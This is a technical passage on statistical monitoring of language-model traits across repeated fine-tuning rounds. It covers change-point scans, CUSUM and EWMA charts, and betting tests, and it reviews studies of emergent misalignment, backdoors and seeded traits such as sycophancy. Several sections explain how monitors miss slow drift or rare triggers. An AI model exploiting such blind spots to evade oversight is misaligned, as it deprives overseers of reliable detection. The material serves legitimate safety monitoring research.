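Usually nobody has specified in advance the round where a change may have happened, so a *likelihood-ratio scan* calculates the same statistic for every candidate round and keeps the largest value. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, trace the idea to Quandt in 1960 and its general theory to Andrews in 1993.

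The scan needs a higher threshold than a test of a single round because it tests every round. In an undirected ten-round lineage it tests ten changes, so a threshold of 3.84 would produce a false jump in about 40% of such lineages. Keeping that rate at 5% requires a threshold of about 7.8, which corresponds to a change of 8.2 points. For a true jump of 8 points, power falls from 78% when the round is named in advance to about 50% with the scan. An evaluator who picks a round from a plot and then tests only that round has scanned by eye, and should use the scan's threshold.

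When the scan looks for a change in mean step, the statistics at neighbouring rounds use almost the same data, so they rise and fall together. The threshold therefore depends on how much of the series the scan covers, not just on the number of rounds. For one parameter in a long series, *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives a threshold of 8.68 for scanning the middle 70% of the series and 9.71 for the middle 90%. Hansen's forecasting lectures, *Structural Breaks* (2012), recommend scanning the middle 70%, because a change too close to either end leaves too little data on one side.

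Even these thresholds can be too low for a short series. Hansen scanned for a change point in a seven-coefficient forecasting equation for US output, fitted to quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. Large-sample theory gave a p-value of 0.8%, but a simulation of the same test gave 10.6%. For a ten-round lineage, the evaluator can set her threshold by scanning simulated undirected lineages, as in the empirical likelihood ratio test.

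### How precisely a scan can date a change

The best-fitting change round is only an estimate, and a scan returns one even when nothing has changed. Hansen gives a formula by Bai for its 95% confidence interval. In the simplest case it extends

11 × (variance of the scatter) / (size of the change)²

rounds on either side. For a 3-point jump in a trait that otherwise only shows measurement noise, this is 11 × 2.25/9, or almost three rounds. For a mean step that goes from 0 to 1, the relevant scatter is the step variance, and the interval extends 44 rounds each way. Nobody could date the onset of such a drift within a ten-round lineage.

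Bai's intervals also tend to be too narrow when the change is small. Elliott and Müller's method covers the true date more reliably, but its intervals can be very long. Hansen's 90% interval for the change in the output equation ran from 1979 to 1982 with Bai's method and from 1981 to 2011 with Elliott and Müller's. Eo and Morley (2015), in *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence sets for the timing of structural breaks*, keep every date whose likelihood is close enough to the maximum. Casini and Perron report that these sets often cover the true date more often than their stated confidence level, so they are longer than Bai's on average. For a lineage, a list of plausible rounds is more useful than a single best one, since the evaluator can check the training logs for each.

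### Several changes at once

A lineage can change more than once, and a search for one change can miss two that cancel out, such as a rise at round 3 and an equal fall at round 8. *Penalised segmentation* looks for all the changes together. It scores each way of dividing the series into segments by adding up how badly a model fits each segment, plus a penalty β for every change point, and picks the division with the lowest total.

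Eleven scores have ten gaps between them, which allows 1,024 segmentations, few enough for a computer to try them all. Thousands of checkpoints allow far too many. PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), the method of Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, works through the series from left to right. At each point t it considers every possible position s for the latest change and calculates

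(lowest cost up to s) + (cost of one segment from s to t) + β

The smallest of these sums is the lowest cost up to t. PELT also discards any earlier position that can no longer be the latest change in a best segmentation. This pruning keeps the answer exact, and if changes occur regularly along the series, the computing time is roughly proportional to the length of the series. The older method of binary segmentation splits the series at the best single change and then searches each part. It is faster than PELT but can miss the best combination of changes.

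The choice of penalty, β, matters more than the choice of algorithm. The Bayesian information criterion, a common choice, sets β to the number of parameters that a change adds, multiplied by the natural logarithm of the number of scores. With eleven scores and two parameters (the size and the round), β is 4.8, well below the 7.8 that a scan for one jump needs. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension of PELT that covers a range of penalties, which would show whether a change point is still found with a stricter penalty.

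### False breaks and hidden breaks

Most segmentation software models the level as constant between changes. A random walk has no constant level, so the software divides it into plateaus. *Spurious Break* (Nunes, Kuan and Newbold, 1995) showed that the estimated break can fall near the middle of a random walk that has no break. *Spurious number of breaks* (Nunes, Newbold and Kuan, 1996) found that using the Bayesian information criterion to select the number of breaks also gives too many.

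The running example has the same problem. Suppose an evaluator uses an ordinary t-test to compare the average of rounds 0 to 4 with the average of rounds 5 to 10. In an undirected lineage, the difference has a true standard deviation of 4.0 points, but the test's standard error is typically about 1.6. The evaluator would therefore find a shift in about 40% of undirected lineages, even without scanning for the best place to split the rounds. The developer might then waste days looking for the fault in round 5.

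Romano and colleagues deal with this by including the random walk in the model. Their method, DeCAFS, gives each fitted step a penalty equal to its square divided by σ², capped at β, and labels the step a jump if the penalty reaches the cap. They tried it on about 4,000 measurements of rock from a borehole, where standard methods found far too many layers and DeCAFS divided the rock much more plausibly. The method still needs a suitable β. With β = 4.8, about a quarter of undirected ten-round lineages would contain at least one false jump.

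Distinguishing a jump from a large random step in the same round also requires information from outside the series, because the scores depend only on the sum of the two. DeCAFS attributes the whole sum to the jump.

The opposite mistake is to take a real break for a random walk. Perron (1989) proved in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* that if a series fluctuates around a trend that breaks once, standard unit-root tests cannot reject a random walk, however long the series. For example, if a trait sits at 50 for rounds 0 to 4 and at 58 from then on, with only measurement noise added, the early scores tend to fall below the overall average and the later ones above it. A fitted mean-reversion equation then gives b of about 0.7, as if most of each deviation carried over to the next round.

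Perron reanalysed the long US series in which Nelson and Plosser had found almost no evidence against random walks. After allowing for a change in level at the 1929 crash, he rejected the random walk for most of them. Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected that he had treated the break dates as known in advance. The same objection applies to fine-tuning. If a developer sees the scores rise at round 7 and only then remembers that the round used a new data source, they should use the scan's threshold.

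### One series with three explanations

The ten-round series used earlier to compare likelihoods was 50, 53, 51, 56, 55, 53, 54, 58, 61, 59 and 60. It looks like a steady rise, but it could also be a plateau near 53 followed by one near 60. The table compares these two models with one that has neither a steady rise nor a shift between plateaus. A lower −2 log L means a better fit.

| Explanation | −2 log L, no random steps | −2 log L, step variance 4 | AICc, step variance 4 |
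|---|---|---|---|
| No trend or jump | 89.0 | 50.4 | 52.9 |
| Steady trend | 42.8 | 48.3 | 53.8 |
| Jump between rounds 6 and 7 | 43.3 | 47.2 | 52.7 |

Without random steps, the trend and the jump fit almost equally well, and a constant level fits far worse. As before, using the true step variance makes an undirected walk plausible, and all three AICc values lie within about one unit of each other. The jump's small lead isn't good evidence for it, because its AICc counts the starting level and the size of the jump as parameters but not the choice of round. Adding the jump lowers −2 log L by 3.3, and the best of ten possible jumps would lower it by at least that much in about half of all undirected lineages.

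Only the trend predicts further movement in the same direction. More analysis of these eleven scores won't settle the matter, but replicate lineages can.

Suppose the evaluator runs eight lineages with independent seeds and makes the same change of data source in each at round 7. If the new source causes a jump of 5 points, the average change in that round will be about 5, with a standard error of 1.03. An average change of 2.9 points is enough to pass the scan's threshold, so the power is about 98%. Under a steady trend, the average change would be about 1 point in every round. If the lineages are undirected walks, the average change would stay near zero and their largest steps would fall in different rounds.

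The evaluator could instead rerun only round 7, eight times, from the saved round 6 model. This takes 8 rounds of training rather than 80, and because she has now named the round in advance, she can use the ordinary threshold. Reruns with the new source and with the old one would also show whether the source is responsible.

Lineages that break together must not share anything else that could explain the break, such as a random seed or a change in the judge or server.

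Replicates can also jump at different times. If many lineages each jump once by 10 points, at random rounds, their average rises by 1 point per round and looks like steady drift. The evaluator needs to look at the individual paths as well as the average.

### Checkpoints within one training run

Some studies of *emergent misalignment* have measured a change point much more finely, by scoring checkpoints within a single training run instead of the models from successive rounds. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The model in these studies never trains on its own output, so the results show how a trait can change during one round, not how it changes over a lineage.

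In *Emergent Misalignment*, an ICLR workshop study, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical or mathematical data. The data for each subject came in normal, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned versions, and they did one training run on each. They saved a checkpoint every two weight updates, which gave 210 to 281 checkpoints per run. A second model scored each checkpoint from 0 to 100 for hallucination and for malicious intent.

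In the misaligned medical runs, hallucination began rising at step 2. Malicious answers began to appear at steps 14 to 16, within the first 3–4% of training, and by step 20 the malice scores were 31 and 47. An evaluator who scored only the finished models would have seen one large jump in each run, but not the order of events.

Park and colleagues propose hallucination as an early warning, with a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps. But the onsets they report are only 12 to 14 steps apart, or 6 to 7 checkpoints. The lead evidently depends on how one defines an onset. Fitting a change point to each curve, with an interval for when it occurred, would make the comparison clearer. They also ran each condition only once, so we can't tell how much the lead varies between seeds.

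The warning can also be false. In the maths runs, hallucination scores passed 60 while malice stayed near zero. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that hallucination increases with any fine-tuning, benign or malicious, and subtracted the scores of a model trained on secure code to correct for this. A monitor based on hallucination would need a similar control. In the same study, insecure code rose above its baseline slightly before broader misalignment did, so this narrow behaviour might be a more specific warning.

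There is a little evidence on whether replicate runs become misaligned at the same step. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) looked for the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared in runs of 40 steps. This was step 8 for both seeds of DeepSeek-V3.1, step 24 for a run of Qwen3-235B, and step 36 for a run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. The two matching seeds are suggestive, but with so few checkpoints they could easily match by chance. The dense scoring also showed that in five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping earlier would have avoided the problem while keeping at least 90% of the performance on the training task.

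Dense scoring could also help test for a suspected jump in repeated fine-tuning. Suppose the evaluator scores 20 checkpoints in every round, and each round's random step builds up evenly across them. The variance of the random change between neighbouring scores then falls from 4 to 0.2, and the standard deviation of an estimated jump falls from 2.7 points to 1.2. A scan must now search 200 places, so it needs a higher threshold, but its power to detect a sudden 5-point jump still rises from about 17% to about 74%.

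That gain depends on the jump happening between two neighbouring checkpoints, and on random steps building up evenly and independently. In a lineage, part of each random step comes from the sample of training data, which stays the same for the whole round. An unusual sample would push the trait the same way at every checkpoint in that round, which would look just like directed drift.

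## CUSUM monitoring while training continues

A scan for change points needs a finished series, but a developer who learns in round 6 that training is pushing a trait upward can still stop. Repeating an ordinary test after every round produces too many false positives. If an evaluator runs the net-change test at the 5% level after each of ten rounds, it will wrongly flag about 19% of undirected lineages as directed at least once, even with perfect measurement. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that anyone who keeps checking a p-value is certain to eventually reject a true null hypothesis.

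Factory inspectors met this problem long ago, when they had to judge after every batch whether a machine had gone out of adjustment, and their methods are known as statistical process control. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that monitoring language models belongs to the same field. The developer computes a score from each interaction, estimates how the score normally behaves, and applies a rule that raises an alarm when the score persistently departs from that behavior. An alarm might lead to recalibration, human review or the suspension of a feature.

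Xie's article is a discussion piece about deployed models and reports no experiments. Its scheme also suits training rounds, but the evaluator has to decide whether "normal" means a stable score or changes between rounds that average zero. A machine in good order makes parts of a constant average size, whereas the score of an undirected lineage follows a random walk and has no constant level to return to.

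### How a CUSUM works

E. S. Page published the cumulative sum chart, or *CUSUM*, in 1954. Let z(t) be the monitored quantity in round t, minus its normal average and divided by its normal standard deviation. Simply adding up the z values would not work. As Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains, that sum is itself a random walk, so it wanders further and further from zero even when nothing is wrong. Page's chart uses

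C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + z(t) − k)

starting from C(0) = 0, and raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting k each round pulls the sum down unless z is persistently high. The reset at zero stops a long quiet period from building up a deficit that a later shift would have to overcome. A second chart, run on −z(t), catches downward shifts.

The best k is half the shift that the evaluator wants to catch. Suppose a shift raises the average of z from 0 to δ. For normal data, the log-likelihood ratio of one observation, which compares its probability with and without the shift, is

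δz − δ²/2 = δ(z − δ/2)

The running sum of z − δ/2 is therefore the log-likelihood ratio divided by δ. The CUSUM restarts this sum whenever the evidence favours no shift, while the sequential likelihood-ratio test keeps a fixed starting point. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, an alarm means that the data since the last restart are more than e⁴ (about 55) times as probable with a shift of one standard deviation as without it. Bourazas credits Moustakides with proving that no other chart with the same frequency of false alarms detects the chosen shift faster on average.

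The *average run length* is the expected number of rounds before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. The software company SAS publishes tables of it, and these are some of the values for charts that watch both directions with k = 0.5:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Average run length, h = 4 | Average run length, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 | 465 |
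| 0.25 | 74 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 38 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The older Shewhart chart looks only at the latest observation and raises an alarm if it is more than three standard deviations from normal. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the Shewhart chart takes 44 observations on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with about 10 for a CUSUM with h = 5. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, taking 2.0 observations compared with 2.6 for the CUSUM, so engineers often run both.

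Sahoo and colleagues also used a rule based only on the current value. Their Goal Drift Index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35 across the three types of task, below the critical value of 0.44. Because the rule does not add up small excesses, an index that stayed slightly above its usual level for many cycles, but below 0.44, would never trigger it.

### Monitoring scores and monitoring steps

A CUSUM on scores detects whether the model has moved. In the running example, it uses z(t) = (y(t) − baseline)/1.5, where the baseline is the round 0 model's trait score and 1.5 is the measurement standard deviation. A CUSUM on steps detects whether something is pushing the model in one direction. It uses z(t) = (y(t) − y(t−1))/2.9, where 2.9 is the standard deviation of a change in score.

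The table shows the results of both on the ten-round series from the earlier sections, which starts at 50. Both use k = 0.5, h = 4, and an assumed baseline of exactly 50. The table omits the downward charts because neither comes near its threshold.

| Round | Score | CUSUM on scores | Change | CUSUM on steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 1.5 | +3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 51 | 1.7 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 56 | 5.2 (alarm) | +5 | 1.2 |
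| 4 | 55 | 8.0 | −1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 53 | 9.5 | −2 | 0 |
| 6 | 54 | 11.7 | +1 | 0 |
| 7 | 58 | 16.5 | +4 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 61 | 23.3 | +3 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 59 | 28.8 | −2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 60 | 35.0 | +1 | 0.1 |

In round 3, the score is 6 points above the baseline, or 4 measurement standard deviations. The first chart rises from 1.7 to 1.7 + 4 − 0.5 = 5.2 and passes its threshold. The score's 5-point change in that round is only 1.7 standard deviations of the round-to-round change, so the second chart rises from 0 to 1.2, and it is back at 0 by round 5.

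The alarm on scores is correct, because measurement noise alone would hardly ever produce this series, but it is almost no evidence of directed drift. A random step stays in the trait, so the score chart counts it again in every later round. In the running example, the ten-round total alone would trigger the score chart in about 73% of undirected lineages, and shorter runs of high or low scores would trigger it in others. Over enough rounds an alarm is certain, since a random walk eventually spends a long time far from where it started. The nominal average run length of 168 rounds applies only to a model that does not change.

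Both charts are useful. If the developer needs a trait to stay below 80, the score matters regardless of what moved it. An alarm on the steps is a reason to look for a cause in the training data or the filter.

Even so, a rise in the step variance can cause an alarm on steps without a push. In Bourazas's example, an upward chart's average run length falls from 200 to about 15 when the standard deviation of the data doubles and the mean stays at zero. A single very large step can also trigger the chart. If a lineage reuses the same random seed, as in the *Break Step* experiments, its repeated random step looks exactly like a push.

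A rough estimate of when a shift began is the round after C was last at zero. This estimate can be far off. In the textbook chapter's worked example, the mean rises after the seventh observation and the alarm comes at the twelfth, but C was last at zero at the first, which puts the estimated start at the second. Once training has stopped, a likelihood-ratio scan gives a better estimate with an interval around it.

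### Measurement noise

The standard tables assume independent observations, but measurement noise makes neighbouring changes in score negatively correlated. Bourazas shows the effect of correlation on a chart with a nominal run length of 200. The true run length is 743 when each observation carries over −0.5 times the previous deviation, and 38 when it carries over +0.5 times. A chart on raw changes will therefore raise fewer false alarms than the evaluator planned, but it will be slow to detect a small push.

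Bourazas's remedy is to forecast each observation from the earlier ones and run the chart on the forecast errors. For the basic model with a mean step of zero, the best forecast is simple to update:

new forecast = old forecast + 0.71 × (score − old forecast)

The 0.71 follows from the step and measurement variances of the running example. In an undirected lineage, the forecast errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If the true mean step is 1 point, the forecasts lag behind the trait and the errors soon average 1.4 points, or half their standard deviation. The mean step is also half the step standard deviation, so in the long run measurement noise has almost no effect on the chart's sensitivity to drift. It only delays the evidence by a fraction of a round.

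On the series above, the chart of forecast errors peaks at 2.0 in round 8, half the height needed for an alarm. The lack of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing is pushing the trait. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the table gives an average delay of 27 rounds with h = 4 and 38 with h = 5. If the mean step were 1, the chart with h = 4 would raise an alarm within ten rounds in roughly one lineage in five. Tuning the chart to this small shift, with k = 0.25 and h = 6.5, shortens the average delay only from 27 rounds to 23 at the same false-alarm rate.

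### Choosing the baseline

The score chart needs a precise baseline, because any error in it enters every later value of z. If a single round 0 score is off by one measurement standard deviation, which happens about a third of the time, the error has the same effect on the chart as a real shift of that size and causes a false alarm after 8.4 rounds on average. Averaging 16 scorings of the round 0 model reduces the typical error to a quarter of a standard deviation, which causes a false alarm after 74 rounds on average.

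The natural baseline for the step chart is zero, but the evaluator still has to estimate the standard deviation. With only ten changes to work from, her estimate could easily be 20% too low. Her thresholds would then also be 20% too low, and false alarms would come every 44 rounds on average instead of every 168.

The first few rounds can serve as the normal period only if nothing is pushing the trait yet. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports this problem in monitoring long conversations. Performance began to decline in the first turn, so the reference period already contained the decline the monitor was meant to catch. Replacing the background decline with a scheduled one did not fix the monitor. A CUSUM tuned on GPT-4o mini caught only 6 of 18 declining conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A threshold rule on another measure caught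 11 and 16, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable conversations. The models in these conversations were fixed, but thresholds tuned on one base model may transfer just as badly between lineages.

A rolling baseline has a similar weakness. If the evaluator subtracts the average of the last five changes from each new one, a steady push disappears from the chart after five rounds, even though the trait keeps rising. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated groups of AI agents and found that fixed baselines flagged ordinary learning, while rolling baselines missed an agent that became harmful slowly enough.

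Control lineages can provide a baseline that accounts for the changes ordinary training produces. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) monitored the training of self-supervised encoders, which learn to represent data without labels. One of its procedures subtracted the median change in control runs at the same epoch, then scaled the remainder by the controls' usual variability. For a trait such as sycophancy, the controls could be lineages whose seed data lack the trait. The chart would then detect drift beyond what the training procedure itself produces. The paper warns that its thresholds have no nominal false-alarm guarantee, and thresholds based on only a few control lineages would have none either.

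During monitoring, the evaluator cannot score all the rounds in random order, because the later models do not exist yet. The evaluator therefore has to correct for any trend in the judge or server by rescoring the round 0 model, preferably with many answers so that the correction adds little noise.

### Pooling eight lineages

Averaging the forecast errors of several lineages in each round reduces their standard deviation but leaves the directed drift unchanged. A mean step of 1 is a shift of 0.5 standard deviations in one lineage, but 0.5 × √8, or 1.4, in the average of eight. The table gives the average delay for k = 0.5, using the standard approximation where SAS has no exact entry.

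| Lineages | Shift, in standard deviations | Delay in rounds, h = 4 | Delay in rounds, h = 5 | Total rounds trained, h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 27 | 38 | 27 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 15 | 19 | 29 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 34 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 5 | 6 | 40 |

The lag in the forecasts adds somewhat less than a round to the delays for four and eight lineages. With eight lineages, the h = 4 chart would still detect the push within ten rounds more than 90% of the time.

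Pooling gives an earlier alarm but takes more computation, since total training before the alarm rises from 27 rounds to 40. The earlier warning is worth the extra computation for a developer who would otherwise release the model from round 20. As with a t-test, the lineages need independent seeds and data.

Starting C at h/2 instead of zero makes the chart detect early shifts even faster. Engineers often do this after adjusting a machine, in case the adjustment failed. The textbook chapter reports that for a shift of one standard deviation and h = 5, this *head start* shortens the average delay from 10.4 observations to 6.4, while the average run length without a shift falls only from 465 to 430. The head start suits repeated fine-tuning because a push from the training procedure should be present from round 1.

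### EWMA charts

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is the main alternative to a CUSUM. It updates a running average

E(t) = λz(t) + (1 − λ)E(t−1)

and raises an alarm when the average leaves a band around zero. Recent rounds count most, and a smaller λ gives the chart a longer memory. (The forecast in the previous remedy is also an EWMA, of the scores themselves, with λ = 0.71.) The band is

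±L√((λ/(2 − λ)) × (1 − (1 − λ)^(2t)))

so it widens over the first rounds and then settles. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the chart has the same run length of 465 without a shift as a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The textbook chapter gives its average delay as 40 observations for a shift of half a standard deviation, 10.4 for one and 3.7 for two. The CUSUM's delays are 38, 10.4 and 4.0, so the choice between them hardly matters.

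The EWMA of the ten-round series' forecast errors peaks at 0.63 in round 8, below the band's upper limit of 0.97 for that round. The EWMA has the same limitations as the CUSUM, including that its result depends on whether it is applied to scores or steps.

### Tests that stay valid whenever the evaluator stops

A CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur but will always raise one eventually. An evaluator who wants to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5% can use *testing by betting*. She starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis in every round. The bets must be fair or unfavourable if the null hypothesis is true, so her expected wealth under the null hypothesis is at most 1 whenever she stops. A process with this property is an *e-process*. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α when the null hypothesis is true. She can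 therefore check her wealth after every round and reject the null hypothesis as soon as her wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

A likelihood ratio makes a suitable bet. To test for a mean step of 1 in the running example, the evaluator multiplies her wealth each round by e^(0.5z − 0.125), where z is the standardised forecast error. On the ten-round series, her wealth peaks at 4.3 in round 8 and ends at 3.3. An undirected lineage has at most a 23% chance of ever reaching 4.3, so the series provides some evidence of a push, but far too little. If the mean step were 1, reaching 20 would take about 27 rounds with one lineage and four or five with eight.

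The bets must be on forecast errors to be fair, because a bet on raw changes could profit from their negative correlation. If the evaluator underestimates the step standard deviation, the bets can also favour her even when the mean step is zero, and the 5% guarantee fails.

#### E-detectors

An e-process works best when the push is present from the start. If it begins after 20 undirected rounds, the evaluator's wealth will typically have shrunk to 0.08 by then, and she must first win that back. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new e-process in every round and adding up the wealth of them all. If L(t) is the factor by which a bet pays off in round t, the total is

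M(t) = L(t) × (M(t−1) + 1)

The added 1 is the new bettor's starting wealth. A CUSUM-style version replaces M(t−1) + 1 with the larger of M(t−1) and 1, which corresponds to keeping only the most successful bettor.

When nothing has changed, the expected total at any stopping time is at most the expected number of rounds up to that time. Suppose the evaluator raises an alarm when the total reaches 168. The total is then at least 168, so the expected number of rounds before a false alarm must also be at least 168. This argument holds as long as each bettor's game is fair when nothing has changed, and it doesn't require normally distributed data, independent observations or simulation. In the ten-round series, the total peaks at 24 in round 8, when its expected value without a push would be 8.

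Shin and colleagues illustrate the method with the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results improved after LeBron James returned in 2014. They monitored the points difference in each game over eight seasons, treating an average of −1 or less as the baseline and an average above 1 as an improvement to detect. They assumed only that no difference would exceed 80 points, and set the threshold so that false alarms would come at least 1,000 games apart on average. The detector raised its alarm during the 2014–15 season. A trait score between 0 and 100 is also bounded, so the approach could work without assuming a normal distribution. But the basketball data included hundreds of games before the alarm, while a ten-round lineage has only ten changes.

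Average run length can also be a misleading guarantee for such a short lineage. A rule that raises an alarm in round 1 half the time and otherwise waits until round 335 has an average run length of 168, yet it would give a false alarm in half of all ten-round lineages. In *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, Ramdas (2026) studies a stricter requirement, that the chance of a false alarm within n observations be at most n divided by the required run length. The e-detectors of Shin and colleagues meet this requirement, so with a threshold of 200, at most 5% of undirected lineages would raise an alarm within ten rounds.

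These detectors need a description of normal behaviour, such as a mean step of at most zero. An evaluator may instead know that training always pushes the trait a little and want to detect when that push changes. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) covers such cases, where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown and belong to the same class. Without a fixed reference, the detector has to estimate normal behaviour from the early rounds, so it cannot detect a push that is constant from round 1.

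### Comparing one model with another

Betting tests can also check a single update. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed one for an auditor who can query two models but cannot inspect their weights. Both models answer the same prompt, and a scoring function rates each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained on the earlier answers to tell the models apart, then places the bet. After each pair of answers, the auditor's wealth is multiplied by

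(1 + φ(old model's score) − φ(new model's score)) / e^ε

The auditor reports a change when the wealth reaches 20. If the network outputs 0.2 for the old answer and −0.1 for the new one, and ε is zero, the wealth grows by 30%. Twelve such pairs in a row would be enough to reach the threshold.

The tolerance ε is the largest change the auditor will accept. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two models' score distributions is at most ε. This distance is the largest average difference that any network of the chosen type could find. Dividing by e^ε makes the bets less profitable, so they cannot make a profit on average when the difference is within the tolerance.

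Richter and colleagues first set ε to zero. They took chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, removed the safety training by further fine-tuning, and saved ten checkpoints of each. For Llama, they ran the test 48 times per checkpoint, with up to 2,000 samples per run. Its detection rate was almost 80% even for the least changed checkpoints, and it needed fewer samples when a model had changed more. When they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds and up to 4,000 samples, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

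They then fine-tuned Llama on five groups of unrelated tasks, and each group made its answers more toxic on average. They set the tolerance to 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only Llama's sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test detected all five models in every run. It detected each model less often as the tolerance approached that model's true distance from the original. One model triggered 3 of 24 tests at tolerances slightly above its estimated distance, a rate above 5%, though chance could explain it.

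In a translation example, the tolerance was the distance between Llama with and without worked examples in its prompt. The test compared Llama with Aya 23 8B, a much better translator, and detected a difference in nearly all 32 runs after 100 samples.

These samples are impressively small, but each observation is an answer, not a training round. With enough answers, a test with zero tolerance would detect movement in an undirected lineage as surely as in a directed one. The distance also has no sign, so comparing every round with round 0 would not by itself show which way the trait was moving. Richter and colleagues add that the test needs a reliable scoring function and can miss rare behaviour, such as a backdoor that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

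A tolerance can hide directed drift if the evaluator applies it to one round at a time. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses betting tests to decide whether each update improved accuracy, worsened it or changed it negligibly. An AI judge predicts the outcome for every prompt, and people label prompts one at a time to correct the judge's errors until the evidence is conclusive. For each update, the chance of a wrong decision is at most a chosen level, such as 5%. In simulations and on two datasets, the method needed fewer labels than the alternatives.

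Suppose a developer uses such a test with a tolerance of 2 points and accuracy falls by 1 point each round. The correct decision is "negligible" every time, but after ten rounds the model is 10 points worse. Comparing each new model with round 0 as well as with its predecessor would reveal the accumulated loss.

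## Experiments on repeated fine-tuning, read with these tests

Roe and colleagues tested seven traits: a mystical, effusive tone that they call bliss, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment, which they seeded with risky financial advice. They trained Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a chat model learned to imitate answers to requests for advice. In document training, a model learned from free-form texts, as it would in pretraining. With both of these methods, they nearly always restarted from the original model. They used the third method, direct preference optimization, with and without restarts.

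Under supervised fine-tuning, most traits faded or held steady. The lucky trait grew when the seed set had 24 examples and each later round used 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, it fell to near zero by round 6. The bliss trait lasted 20 rounds with enough data but did not grow. When a trait grew, the writing usually got worse, and the model with the strongest lucky trait ended up producing little except emojis.

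Across three traits, document training produced growth in 12 of 270 trials (4.4%): five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment.

### How often a random walk passes the 15-point rule

A run counts as growth if its trait score is at least 15 points above the seeded model's in any round from the fourth on. One high score is enough, so a longer run has more chances to pass. The rule also compares every round with the same seeded model's score, so if that score is low by chance, every later round is more likely to pass.

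The paper's text doesn't give the number of rounds for the 270 document trials, but it follows several of the chat runs to round 6. The table therefore shows how often an undirected walk would pass in six rounds and in ten. It assumes a measurement standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the running example, and ignores the ends of the scale.

| Step standard deviation | Passes in 6 rounds | Expected in 270 trials | Passes in 10 rounds | Expected in 270 trials |
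|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3% | 1 | 2% | 5 |
| 2.4 | 1.1% | 3 | 4.5% | 12 |
| 3.2 | 4.3% | 12 | 12% | 31 |
| 4 | 9% | 24 | 19% | 52 |

Random steps with a standard deviation of 2.4 points per round would produce all 12 cases in ten rounds without any directed drift. For six rounds, the standard deviation would have to be 3.2 points. Both values are plausible when a round trains on only 30 or 50 texts.

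Measurement noise alone could even produce 12 cases. If the traits never moved but each score had a standard deviation of 5 points, about 4.4% of six-round runs would pass. Each score uses only 12 questions, so the noise would be that large if the model answered each question once and the grades for repeated answers had a standard deviation of 17 points. Roe and colleagues chose 15 points to stay above the noise of their scoring, but they don't report how large that noise is. Scoring a few of the seeded models twice would give an estimate.

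The rule also often misses slow growth. With the running example's variances and a mean step of 1, about 5% of lineages would pass in six rounds and 28% in ten. So the 12 cases are weak evidence of directed drift, and the other 258 are weak evidence against it.

A better test would use the net change in every trial. The 270 trials form 12 sweeps, one for each combination of three traits and four models. An evaluator could average the net changes within each sweep and run a t-test on the 12 averages. If the step standard deviation were 3.2 and the sweeps did not differ in direction, this test would have about 80% power to detect an average change of 1.5 points over six rounds. There are therefore enough trials to detect a general direction, but not to determine whether any single trial drifted.

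### Why the decay of traits matters

A random walk with small, constant steps can explain the number of rises but not the rest of the results. It moves down as often as up, so it predicts about as many 15-point falls as 15-point rises. Roe and colleagues report that traits mostly decayed or stayed the same. They don't count the large falls, but 25 against the 12 rises would be enough for a sign test to reject equal chances at the 5% level. The count should include only trials that start well above 15, since a trait that starts at 10 cannot fall 15 points.

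Mean reversion fits the decay better. Each restarted model begins with the original model's low trait level and copies its predecessor imperfectly, which pulls the trait back towards that level. More data should make the copy more faithful and bring b closer to 1, as it does for a Bayesian learner with a prior. The bliss results match this, since the score held roughly steady with 250 or 1,000 answers per round.

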